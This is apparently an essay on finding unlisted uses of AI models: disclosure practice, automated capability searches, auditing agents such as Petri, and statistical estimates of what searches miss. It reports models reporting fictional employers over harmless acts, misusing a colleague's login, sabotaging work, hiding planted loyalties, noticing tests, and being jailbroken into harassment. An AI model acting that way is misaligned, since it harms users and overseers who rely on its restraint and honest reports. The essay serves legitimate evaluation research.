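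Even those two facts could help an attacker. The physicists thought their one great advantage over the scientists who built the first bomb was knowing that it could be done. Attackers who hear that somebody has found a new way to misuse a model likewise learn that it is worth looking.

An announcement helps people exploit a new use more when little work remains after they hear the idea. Someone who learns that a bomb is possible still has years of work to do, but someone who hears "Enter a class that nobody else enters" needs only an afternoon to bake the biscuits. The committee could not usefully describe that strategy without teaching it. For simple uses like this, the evaluator should make the fix before publishing. The committee could merge the smallest classes first and explain why afterwards. If the model's weights are already public, nobody can fix every copy, so the evaluator may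 have to keep quiet for longer or find a defence outside the model.

Keeping everything secret has drawbacks too. Other developers can't test for a use they haven't heard of, and outsiders can't check the finding, as Wellerstein's trouble with the Nth Country Experiment shows. Secret defensive work can also look like offensive work. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported its germ factory to the White House. After the story came out, a European official complained in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) that it would help other countries pass off questionable work as defence. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty against germ weapons, thought such research should be open.

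Tucker argues that secrecy also protects less than people expect, because leaks are more likely to come from trusted insiders than from burglars. He proposes that governments declare all their biodefence projects, including classified ones, but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. He would require any agency that wants more secrecy to justify it.

AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control over who sees dangerous findings, and responsible disclosure, which usually means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. Evaluators could tell the public what kind of harm was possible, which models were affected and whether the developer had dealt with it. They could share the method with other developers and government institutes so that they can test their own models, and give the working prompts only to the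 few people who need them.

Before releasing the public version, the evaluator can give the draft to a capable person who has not seen the method, along with an ordinary model and a week to recreate the use. If that person succeeds, the draft reveals too much.

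## Using AI models to search for untested capabilities

Human red teams are expensive, and they find only what their members think of trying. An AI model can write and mark thousands of tasks for a few hundred dollars, so researchers have built programs in which one model searches for what another can do. Some search for any capability, while others search for a behaviour that a researcher has already named and are much less likely to find a use that nobody has listed.

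### Automated Capability Discovery

The clearest example of an open search comes from Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks, and another, the "subject", attempts them. The same model can play both parts. The program repeats five steps:

1. It keeps an archive of earlier tasks and records whether the subject succeeded at each. The archive starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and the scientist sees a sample of it.
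2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks. It writes a description, two versions of the task with different data, instructions for the subject and a short program to score the answers. It also sees how the subject does on a draft, and has up to five rounds to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
3. The program converts the new family's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It finds the five nearest tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new family is "interestingly new" compared with them. If not, the program discards it.
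4. The subject attempts the task five times. The scoring program checks answers where only one is correct, and otherwise GPT-4o acts as the judge. The subject needs a success rate of 60% to pass.
5. The task and its result go into the archive, where they can influence later proposals.

Suppose the scientist invents a flower show and asks which class attracts the fewest entries. The first draft lists three years of entries: 31, 28 and 30 for roses, 5, 6 and 7 for lilies, and 9, 3 and 2 for sweet peas. The subject correctly names sweet peas every time, with 14 entries against 18 for lilies, so the scientist makes the task harder by listing 20 classes and changing some of their names halfway through.

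The nearest tasks in the archive include finding the cheapest dish on a menu and the driest month in a weather table. GPT-4o classifies the new task as different enough to keep because of the changing names. The subject model then succeeds in four of five attempts, and the task enters the archive under a name like "compare totals in untidy tables". When the scientist model is next given this task as context, it might generate one about tracing a family through parish records that spell the surname in several ways.

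The baking committee's chatbot used the same ability, comparing totals, to find the rye biscuit class. But the archive would record only that the subject has this ability, and somebody would still have to realise that a neglected class is easy to win.

### What the search found

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models.

| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Share of proposals kept | Groups of similar tasks |
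|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 28% | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% | 46 |

Using GPT-4o to search for its own capabilities cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task kept. At the end, about a fifth of its proposals were still passing the novelty check, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

GPT-4o unexpectedly solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues about five neighbours, their pets and their drinks, although Lu and colleagues could not find that version online. It also made some surprisingly basic mistakes, such as answering 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. Llama 3 8B could not rotate a grid of nine numbers, and on one puzzle it repeated the same few sentences until it reached its length limit. All these models are long out of date, so the results are now more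 useful as a test of the method than as a description of what AI can do.

To check the automatic marking, Lu and colleagues paid people who had used chatbots to review tasks from GPT-4o's search of itself. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and Lu and colleagues compared their verdicts with the automatic ones:

| | Judge accepted the answer | Judge rejected the answer |
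|---|---|---|
| People accepted it | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| People rejected it | 17.0% | 4.5% |

Lu and colleagues describe this as good agreement with a slight bias towards accepting answers. They report an F1 score of 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The formula is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the share of answers that both accepted, b the share that only the judge accepted, and c the share that only the people accepted. But a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 2 × 78.6 / (2 × 78.6 + 21.5) ≈ 0.88, which is slightly better. The actual judge rejected only about a fifth of the answers that people considered wrong (4.5 out of 21.5). People also accepted most of the answers that it rejected.

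The reviewers could also be wrong, since they had at most two minutes for each task. Still, an evaluator should treat each result in the archive, success or failure, as a lead to check.

### Other ways to choose the next task

*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes task elicitation, a method that starts from an existing test. A "profiler" model reads another model's answers, scores and reasoning, guesses why it fails, and writes new questions to test the guess. The method keeps a varied set of questions that the model gets wrong and groups them into tasks described in plain English.

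This search produced hundreds of tasks, which revealed failures in several models. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini tended to make things up when a question repeated false claims, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed too close a connection between quantum computing and human-level AI. Questions written to expose failures in a strong model generally exposed failures in weaker models too.

The program discards questions that the model answers correctly, so it would usually discard evidence of a surprising ability. It would keep that evidence if the test counted harmful answers as failures. Brown and colleagues used 300 invented people as targets and got models to write personalised harassment by presenting it as therapy or gossip. Their search showed what a user could get the models to do, though the researchers had chosen harassment as the subject.

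Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, try to reduce the number of tests needed. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 tasks to test them. They place the capabilities on a map, with similar ones close together, and assume that a model's scores change smoothly across it. After testing a few capabilities, their program predicts the scores for the others and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It can then choose the next test that should reduce the total uncertainty most, a method known as active learning.

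In a simple version, the uncertainty (variance) at every point on the map starts at 1. An exact test of one capability reduces the uncertainty at distance d to

1 − e^(−d²).

That leaves 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, so a program looking for the most uncertain point would test somewhere far away next. This is a sensible way to cover a large map with few tests, but the formula uses only distances, not scores, so a startling result would not by itself make the program search nearby. It could affect the search indirectly if the program then revised its estimate of how quickly scores change across the map.

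A surprising ability is also likely to break the assumption of smoothness, because the model does much better at it than at similar tasks. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest looking for a model's strengths with a different rule, designed to find high scores. They also plan to let the program add capabilities during the search. The version they tested was limited to the original 78.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus et al., 2026) describes a program that changes the models along with the tasks. It makes new models by mixing the weights of models trained from the same base and adding small random changes. Another model writes tasks and makes them harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the current models pass. The program keeps models that do well and models that succeed at tasks where better models fail.

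It measures a group of models by coverage, the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly. If one model solves questions 1 to 6 on a ten-question test and another solves questions 4 to 8, their coverage is 80%, although their individual scores are 60% and 50%.

Across four model families, groups of eight evolved models averaged about 10% better coverage than a single larger model. But each group had eight attempts at each question, while the larger model had one. The groups did only about 2% better than one small general-purpose model that answered every question eight times. The evolved models had gained some new skills, but the extra attempts probably explain most of the groups' advantage over the larger model.

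Dai and colleagues were trying to build better models, so some of their choices do not suit a safety evaluator. For example, their program removes any task that no current model can solve, which is a good way to get rid of broken tasks. An evaluator would want to keep the unsolved tasks that are working and try them on the next model, since a first success might be the earliest sign of a new ability.

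### Searches for a named behaviour

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train a model, the investigator, to find prompts that make a target model produce a chosen response. They first give the target model many ordinary prompts and record its responses. They then train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. Next, they reward the investigator for finding prompts that make the chosen response more likely.

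An investigator trained only in this way tends to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore train several in turn and penalise each for using its predecessors' prompts. The reward is

log P − λ log Q,

where P is the chance that the prompt produces the desired response, Q is the chance that the earlier investigators would have suggested the prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

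Suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar prompt with P = 0.9 and Q = 0.5 scores about 0.24 with natural logarithms, and an unfamiliar one with P = 0.3 and Q = 0.001 scores about 2.25. The second prompt works only a third as often but scores much higher, so the next investigator learns to look for prompts like it. On one set of harmful requests, the trained investigators found a successful prompt for every request they tried on Llama 3.1 8B.

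This is a fixed-goal search, so it can find a novel strategy for getting a response that somebody has specified, but it can't discover that a different response would also be dangerous.

Auditing agents extend the search to longer conversations. They mostly test what a model tends to do, but they can also reveal what it is able to do. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation, and an "auditor" model plays the user and invents the tools and documents that the target model sees. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception.

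In a pilot with 111 written situations and 14 models, some models tried to report their fictional employers for supposed wrongdoing that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic has since used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make the tool independent of any AI developer.

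A companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one behaviour in more depth. It turns a researcher's description of the behaviour into many scenarios, plays them out and reports how often the behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues recommend using Petri to find a behaviour and Bloom to find out how common it is.

| Method | What people supply | What the program looks for |
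|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery | A few trivial tasks | New tasks, whether or not the subject can do them |
| Joint evolution | Starting models and tasks | New tasks and models with different skills |
| Active learning | A subject area | A model's score on each listed capability |
| Task elicitation | An existing test | Patterns in what a model gets wrong |
| Petri | Situations and scoring scales | Worrying behaviour in those situations |
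| Bloom | One behaviour | How often it occurs |
| Investigator agents | One desired response | Prompts that produce it |

Only the first two methods can extend their search to capabilities that nobody listed. The others could still reveal one by accident, and Anthropic advises people to read Petri's transcripts carefully as well as looking at the scores. But if a model playing a dishonest accountant turned out to be very good at forging signatures, scoring only for deception would not direct the search to explore that skill further.

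### Blind spots that models share

The search covers only uses that the scientist model can propose. If the scientist and the subject are the same model, or were trained on much the same data, they may miss the same uses. A person could then find, by accident, a use that neither model would have suggested.

When Lu and colleagues repeated GPT-4o's search of itself three times, it found broadly similar kinds of task each time. They interpret this as a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but the similarity could equally come from the scientist, which was also GPT-4o every time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist instead, it covered most of the same areas but added many tasks in others, such as quantum-inspired linguistics. The subject was still GPT-4o, so the new tasks came from the change of scientist.

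The choice of model matters in Bloom too. When asked to write political scenarios, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4's leaned more towards one side. In another experiment, researchers instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, this model's average score differed from a normal model's by only about one point, compared with about six points when other models ran them.

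Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists, and Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a panel of different models. This should help, but less than a simple calculation implies. If each of five models misses 70% of unlisted uses independently, all five miss only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Suppose instead that 40% of the uses are invisible to every model, and that each model has an even chance of finding any of the rest. One model still misses 70%, but five together miss

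0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 42%.

A hundred models would still miss 40%. To find the rest, the evaluators need another source of ideas, perhaps people in unusual jobs who have never written about their work online. The evaluators could add these people's suggestions to the archive for the scientist to develop.

Using a better model to write the test questions can also help. When Brown and colleagues looked for inconsistent forecasts by GPT-4o, questions from DeepSeek-R1 exposed nearly twice as much inconsistency as questions from Llama 3.1 70B. But inconsistency is a known type of mistake, and a model that is good at finding it may not be good at proposing new uses.

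### New wording and new uses

The novelty check in Automated Capability Discovery compares descriptions of tasks, but tasks with very different descriptions can require the same ability. For example, after a model has written a poem about a railway in the style of a recipe, asking it for one about a lighthouse in the style of a tax form may reveal little more about what it can do.

Tasks from Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the check more than twice as often as tasks from GPT-4o, although GPT-4o checked both sets. Claude's tasks were more abstract and combined more fields. They may have tested more abilities, but the number of tasks kept does not establish this, because a task could pass just by combining subjects in an unusual way.

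For an evaluator, the opposite mistake, rejecting a useful task as a duplicate, is worse. The program might reject "find the baking class with the fewest entries" because the archive already contains "find the month with the lowest sales". Both tasks test the same ability, but the first could help someone win a prize by entering the class with the least competition, while the second helps prepare a sales report.

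One remedy would be to have the scientist describe a user, a goal and the available resources along with each ability. The filter could then keep a familiar ability if it served a new goal. A second model could go through the archive and suggest what people in different circumstances might do with each success. These changes would give people many more candidates to review, and most would be useless, but the committee would have a chance of seeing strategies such as entering the class that nobody else enters.

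### Answers that the judge cannot check

Lu and colleagues argue that a model can often recognise a correct solution it could not have produced. This is true of a sudoku, where checking the rows, columns and boxes is much easier than filling them in, but less true of an essay on an invented language. In their survey, the judge agreed with people least on the tasks that people rated very difficult.

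One of their published successes shows how a judge can miss a mistake. GPT-4o had to write a mathematical model of life in a cave lit by glowing crystals. Its equation for the amount of crystal, x, was equivalent to

dx/dt = rx − sx,

where r is the rate of growth and s the rate of loss. Unless r and s happen to be equal, the crystals either multiply without limit or dwindle away. GPT-4o nevertheless listed four states in which a steady amount of crystal remained, without mentioning this condition.

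In another example published as a success, GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. On the simplest reading, the front view is a square four units high with a triangle three units high on top, for a total height of seven units. The side view is only five units high, so no solid could match both. GPT-4o described a pyramid and did not mention the conflict.

A published failure is also doubtful. The published instructions were to make a cipher from the names of colours, but GPT-4o used animals and otherwise encoded the message perfectly. In the same collection, the answer to a question about Lojban, an invented language, is about another called Ithkuil. Each task family had two versions of its task, so the program or the researchers may have paired some answers with the wrong version. In that case, GPT-4o may have followed its instructions exactly.

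Mistakes like these can put an unlisted use among the failures, as happened with the airline upgrade, or among many false successes.

Evaluators can avoid some of the trouble by asking for answers that a program can test, such as code, or by combining the verdicts of several judges. Afkanpour and colleagues mention the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how reliable each judge is from the pattern of their disagreements. It works well if the judges make different mistakes, but it can't detect a bad argument that every judge accepts, because it relies on disagreement.

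A third option is to use models to select which agent actions people review. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, did not flag an AI agent's problematic action as suspicious. The researchers instead use a program that doesn't need a list of the kinds of misbehaviour beforehand. It summarises each action, places similar ones together on a map and directs human reviewers to the most distinctive.

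This is a good way to catch actions that a judge would miss, provided they look unusual. If a model read twenty years of baking results, that action probably wouldn't stand out on the map, because it would sit among hundreds of other actions that involve reading tables. The reviewers also see only what agents did on assigned tasks, so *Hodoscope* complements an open search but cannot replace it.

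### Tasks made only of text

Each task in Automated Capability Discovery consists of one written question and one written answer. Lu and colleagues told the scientist model not to use the internet or the computer's files, and ran its code in a closed environment. These precautions were sensible for a program that writes and runs thousands of unpredictable tasks, but together with the question-and-answer format they ruled out any use that depends on a tool, a long exchange or another person. Lu and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents, images and other kinds of input.

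In Petri, the auditor model simulates the target's tools. If the target orders yeast, the auditor writes the shop's reply. This can show whether the target would try to order yeast, but it is a poor way to discover a flaw in the shop's website that lets anyone order for free, because the auditor would have to know about the flaw or make one up. Some affordances exist only in the real world, and a simulation can omit them without anyone noticing.

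Capable models also increasingly recognise simulations and change their behaviour. Anthropic's add-on for Petri is designed to prevent this by using the instructions and software that surround a model in real use. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) take the beginning of a real coding session and have an auditor continue it. In 900 audits, the models remarked on being tested no more often than in real, unaudited sessions.

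Their method exposed different problems in different models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to misuse a colleague's login details, while Kimi K3 was the most likely to treat a question about a fault as an instruction to fix it. But the researchers chose these behaviours and told the auditor to steer towards them, so the search was no more open than before, although the setting was more realistic.

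### Testing the search itself

Researchers can measure how well an auditing agent works by planting problems for it to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. They then compared tools that an auditing agent could use to uncover these behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work openly, and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless models.

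These results are encouraging for auditing but less informative about finding unlisted uses, because the agent in *AuditBench* is searching for a behaviour known to have been planted. An evaluator with a new model does not know whether there is anything to find.

A closer test would plant an unusual ability in a model and then run an open search without mentioning it. One team could train the model to recognise which village a recipe came from by its spelling mistakes. Another team, unaware of this, could run Automated Capability Discovery for 5,000 rounds and report what it found. The first team could then check whether the search produced a suitable task, whether the novelty filter kept it, whether the judge marked it correctly, and whether anyone noticed that the ability could be used to identify an anonymous author.

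## Estimating how much the search has left unfound

Evaluators can test a search method by planting an ability in a model, but they also want to know how much a search of a new model has missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wondered how many new species he would catch in another two. Statisticians answer questions like his by looking at the species caught only once or twice, because these give the most information about the species not yet caught.

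An evaluator can treat each probe of a model as a trap and each kind of behaviour as a species. Suppose the baking committee reruns 1,000 requests chosen at random from those visitors sent the chatbot last summer, and sorts the responses by what the chatbot did. It finds 40 kinds of behaviour. Suggesting a recipe appears hundreds of times, but 12 kinds, including writing a limerick about a judge, appear only once, and 6 appear twice.

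### The chance that the next probe shows something new

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on this problem while breaking German naval ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance of something new ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of probes. For the committee this is 12 / 1,000, or 1.2%, so it should expect to run about 83 more probes before it sees a new kind.

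This works because any of the 1,000 probes could have come last. A probe in that position would have shown something new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 12 of the probes.

A common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Here that is about 0.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 2.2%. The error can be larger for some mixes of frequencies. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61 / n, which for 1,000 probes means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points.

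### How many kinds there are

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a low figure for the total number of kinds:

total ≈ S + [(n − 1) / n] × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of kinds seen so far. The committee gets 40 + 0.999 × 144 / 12, or about 52, so it has probably missed at least 12 kinds. If 24 kinds had appeared twice instead of 6, the formula would add only 3, because a search that keeps meeting its rare kinds again has probably met most of them.

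Chao offered only a lower bound because any amount of unseen probability can be split among arbitrarily many species, as *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains. The committee's 1.2% could consist of 12 kinds that each appear once in 1,000 requests, or 12,000 kinds that each appear once in a million.

### One behaviour that never appeared

The Good–Turing figure is the combined probability of everything unseen, while *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) deals with the probability of each unseen outcome. For a single named behaviour, evaluators can use the rule of three. If a behaviour has rate p, the chance of missing it in all n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n. If the chatbot never insulted a contestant in 1,000 probes, the committee can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about 0.3% of such requests, which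 could still mean up to about 3,000 insults in a million requests.

The named behaviour can be broad, such as "anything our reviewers would call harmful". If the reviewers saw nothing harmful in 1,000 random probes, the 0.3% limit covers every harm they would have recognised, including those nobody had listed. It does not cover a use that looks innocent, such as reading old baking results.

### Counting species in software

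Software testers already use these estimates. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each path an input can take through a program's code as a species. In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL ran for a week on an image-decoding library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
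| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input shows something new | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL found no crashes. Böhme counted a crash as a separate species, so any crash would have been a new species. The chance that the next input would cause a crash could therefore be no higher than the chance that it would reveal a new species.

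The estimate of the total was less accurate. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths. If that was 77.6% of them, the total was about 6,370. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. Chao's formula gives a lower bound only on average, and only if the odds of finding each species stay fixed. AFL changes those odds by building on inputs that have already reached new paths.

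Böhme also ran AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates improved as the number of inputs grew. But the estimates could not predict sudden progress. Ten minutes into one run on the image library, AFL had covered 70.5% of the code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but AFL reached 83.3%. A red team that discovers a new style of prompt could similarly exceed a forecast.

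Liyanage and colleagues tested seven ways of estimating the total amount of code a fuzzer can reach. On five small programs where they knew the true total, most of the estimates eventually came close. On real programs, the early estimates were often far too low. The researchers call such estimates "false peaks". After 15 minutes on the video program ffmpeg, the fuzzer had covered 13,900 blocks of code, and all seven methods put the total below 14,000. After a week, it had covered 22,555.

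Nobody has found a reliable remedy. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) tried six standard statistical distributions in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*. The one that fitted the data best was no better at estimating total reachable coverage.

### When to stop searching

The simplest stopping rule is to stop testing once the estimated chance of finding something new falls below a threshold set beforehand. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the Good–Turing estimate can keep testers working too long when one test reveals several new things at once. Their method counts the tests that contain something seen in no other test, rather than the things themselves. If the committee's 12 one-off kinds had all come from 5 long conversations, the estimate would be 0.5% instead of 1.2%. On eight programs,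 the method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's, and testers using Good–Turing would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. Evaluators of AI agents should probably count this way too, since a single run can contain dozens of behaviours.

The committee can base the threshold on the cost of searching. If it costs £2 to run and read a probe, the expected cost of finding the next new kind is about £2 / 0.012, or £167. The committee should keep searching as long as a new kind is worth more than that.

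Another proposal is to trust an estimate of the total only once as many kinds have appeared twice as have appeared once. With 12 kinds seen once and 6 seen twice, the committee would have to keep searching. The mathematical argument for this rule applies only when all kinds are equally common. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan to test the rule on real programs and on artificial ones with known totals.

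### What language models know but have not said

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the method to language models. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, discarded names they could not find in reference sources, and counted how often each theorem appeared. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the researchers estimated that it knew 1,189. The older GPT-3.5 named 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064.

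To check the method, they hid some of the answers and predicted how many theorems would appear only in the hidden part. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one to three times the size of the visible part, but the published totals look ahead to 100 times the sample. In its basic form, the estimate of how many new kinds would appear in t times as many further probes is

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

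With t = 100, the committee's first two terms would be 1,200 and −60,000. Li, Xin and colleagues shrink the later terms to keep the estimate stable, but their checks do not show that the estimate is accurate that far ahead.

Some of their estimates are inconsistent. A second count accepted lemmas, formulas, conjectures and similar items as well as theorems, so each model's total should have been at least as high as its total for theorems alone. Yet the estimate fell from 241 to 203 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 515 to 478 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers also acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it, so the totals are weak evidence of what a model could do with its knowledge.

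### Forecasting a rare behaviour

The rule of three treats all failed attempts alike, although some may have come much closer to succeeding than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request, they measure the model's chance of producing the forbidden answer, since even a model that nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of doing so. They then fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

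Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in 10⁸ attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10⁴, so a tenfold increase in requests halves the exponent. If this pattern continues, the most effective of 10,000 requests will work once in 100 attempts, and the most effective of 100,000 will work once in ten. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen none of them work.

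Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

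A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer could use such a forecast to fix a weakness before release. However, the test and deployment requests in these experiments came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach when it fails. Someone also has to name a behaviour before this method can be used to forecast it.

### Where the estimates fail

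In most searches for unlisted uses, people and programs follow up whatever looks promising instead of drawing probes at random, which raises the chance of finding related behaviour. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias. An automated search like that of Lu and colleagues causes a different problem, because their program discards tasks that resemble earlier ones. Almost every kind left in the archive would appear only once, so f₁ / n would be close to 100% however thorough the search had been. An evaluator would need to count the discarded tasks as well.

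Even random probes cover only the source they come from. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. Last summer's visitors mostly asked the chatbot about bread, so the committee's 1.2% figure doesn't cover people who upload twenty years of results.

The figures also depend on how people sort the behaviours, so they can change even if the chatbot stays the same. If a second committee member decided that 6 of the 12 one-off kinds belonged with common kinds, the chance of novelty would fall to 0.6% and the estimated total to about 37. If someone else counted every limerick as a separate kind, both figures could be much higher.

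What f₁ / n estimates also depends on who supplies the probes. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that with a fuzzer, it reflects the inputs the fuzzer tends to generate. With reports from people trying out a program, it estimates the chance that the next user meets an unseen defect. The estimate, which they describe as an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time.

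Attackers choose their requests, so a behaviour that appears in response to one in a million ordinary requests may appear every time for an attacker who knows what to ask.

None of these estimates takes account of severity. A limerick and a method of fraud each count as one kind. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) proposes a score that gives each undiscovered problem a weight for severity. After k random tests, the expected score is

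w₁(1 − q₁)ᵏ + w₂(1 − q₂)ᵏ + …,

where w is a problem's weight and q is the chance that one test reveals it. After 1,000 tests, a problem with weight 1 that shows up once in 1,000 tests adds about 0.4 to the score. One with weight 1,000 that shows up once in 10,000 adds about 905. This is a better guide to what matters, but someone has to supply a weight and a probability for each problem, and nobody can do that for a use they have not thought of.

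### What an evaluation report can claim

The committee could accurately report: "We drew 1,000 requests at random from last summer's visitors and sorted the responses by purpose into 40 kinds. We estimate that between 0.2% and 2.2% of further requests from the same source would produce a kind we have not seen, and that there are at least about 52 kinds." Readers could use these estimates to judge whether more probes of the same sort would be worthwhile. They could not conclude that the chatbot was 98.8% safe, because some of the 40 known kinds might be harmful and the unseen ones might all be harmless.

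The report should also give the sorting rules and say how many kinds were seen exactly once and exactly twice, so that others can repeat the calculation. A second person could sort the same responses independently. The committee could use the first 500 probes to predict how many new kinds would appear in the other 500, and publish the prediction next to the result.

Red teams do not probe at random, but evaluators can estimate what they have missed with a method that software testers use with independent inspectors. If one team finds 20 uses, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain unfound. But if both teams tend to notice the same things, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

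When more probes from one source are unlikely to reveal anything new, evaluators should therefore try another source before they stop. The committee could take its next 1,000 requests from people who enter every class in the show.

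## Learning from use after release

A model has far more users than testers, so some uses that testers did not list will probably be discovered only after release. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, argues that deployment will reveal behaviour nobody could fully anticipate, however well a developer trains its model. CSIS wants American agencies that buy advanced models to require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs, because tests before release cannot predict every risk.

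The baking committee could have learned about the rye biscuits from the first beginner to win with them, provided somebody asked how it happened.

### Grouping conversations without naming the topics first

No team could read the millions of messages that people send a popular chatbot every day, and many users would object if one tried. Anthropic built a program called Clio, which uses Claude to summarise and group conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

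1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. For the beginner at the baking show, the answer might be "find patterns in old competition results".
2. The program turns each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard method that puts each item in the group with the nearest average.
3. Claude reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
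4. The program sorts the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands.
5. The analyst explores the groups on a map, which can show their size, how fast they are growing or how often Claude refused.

Someone still has to choose the question in the first step, even though the topics don't have to be named in advance. If the question were which language people used, the groups would not show anything about biscuits.

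In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can recover common topics, but weak evidence that it would pick out a single unusual conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues then ran Clio on a million real conversations. Building websites and apps accounted for more than 10% of them. Some smaller groups were about interpreting dreams, running fantasy role-playing games and improving traffic flow. Clio also found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single one of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a spam network, which Anthropic banned.

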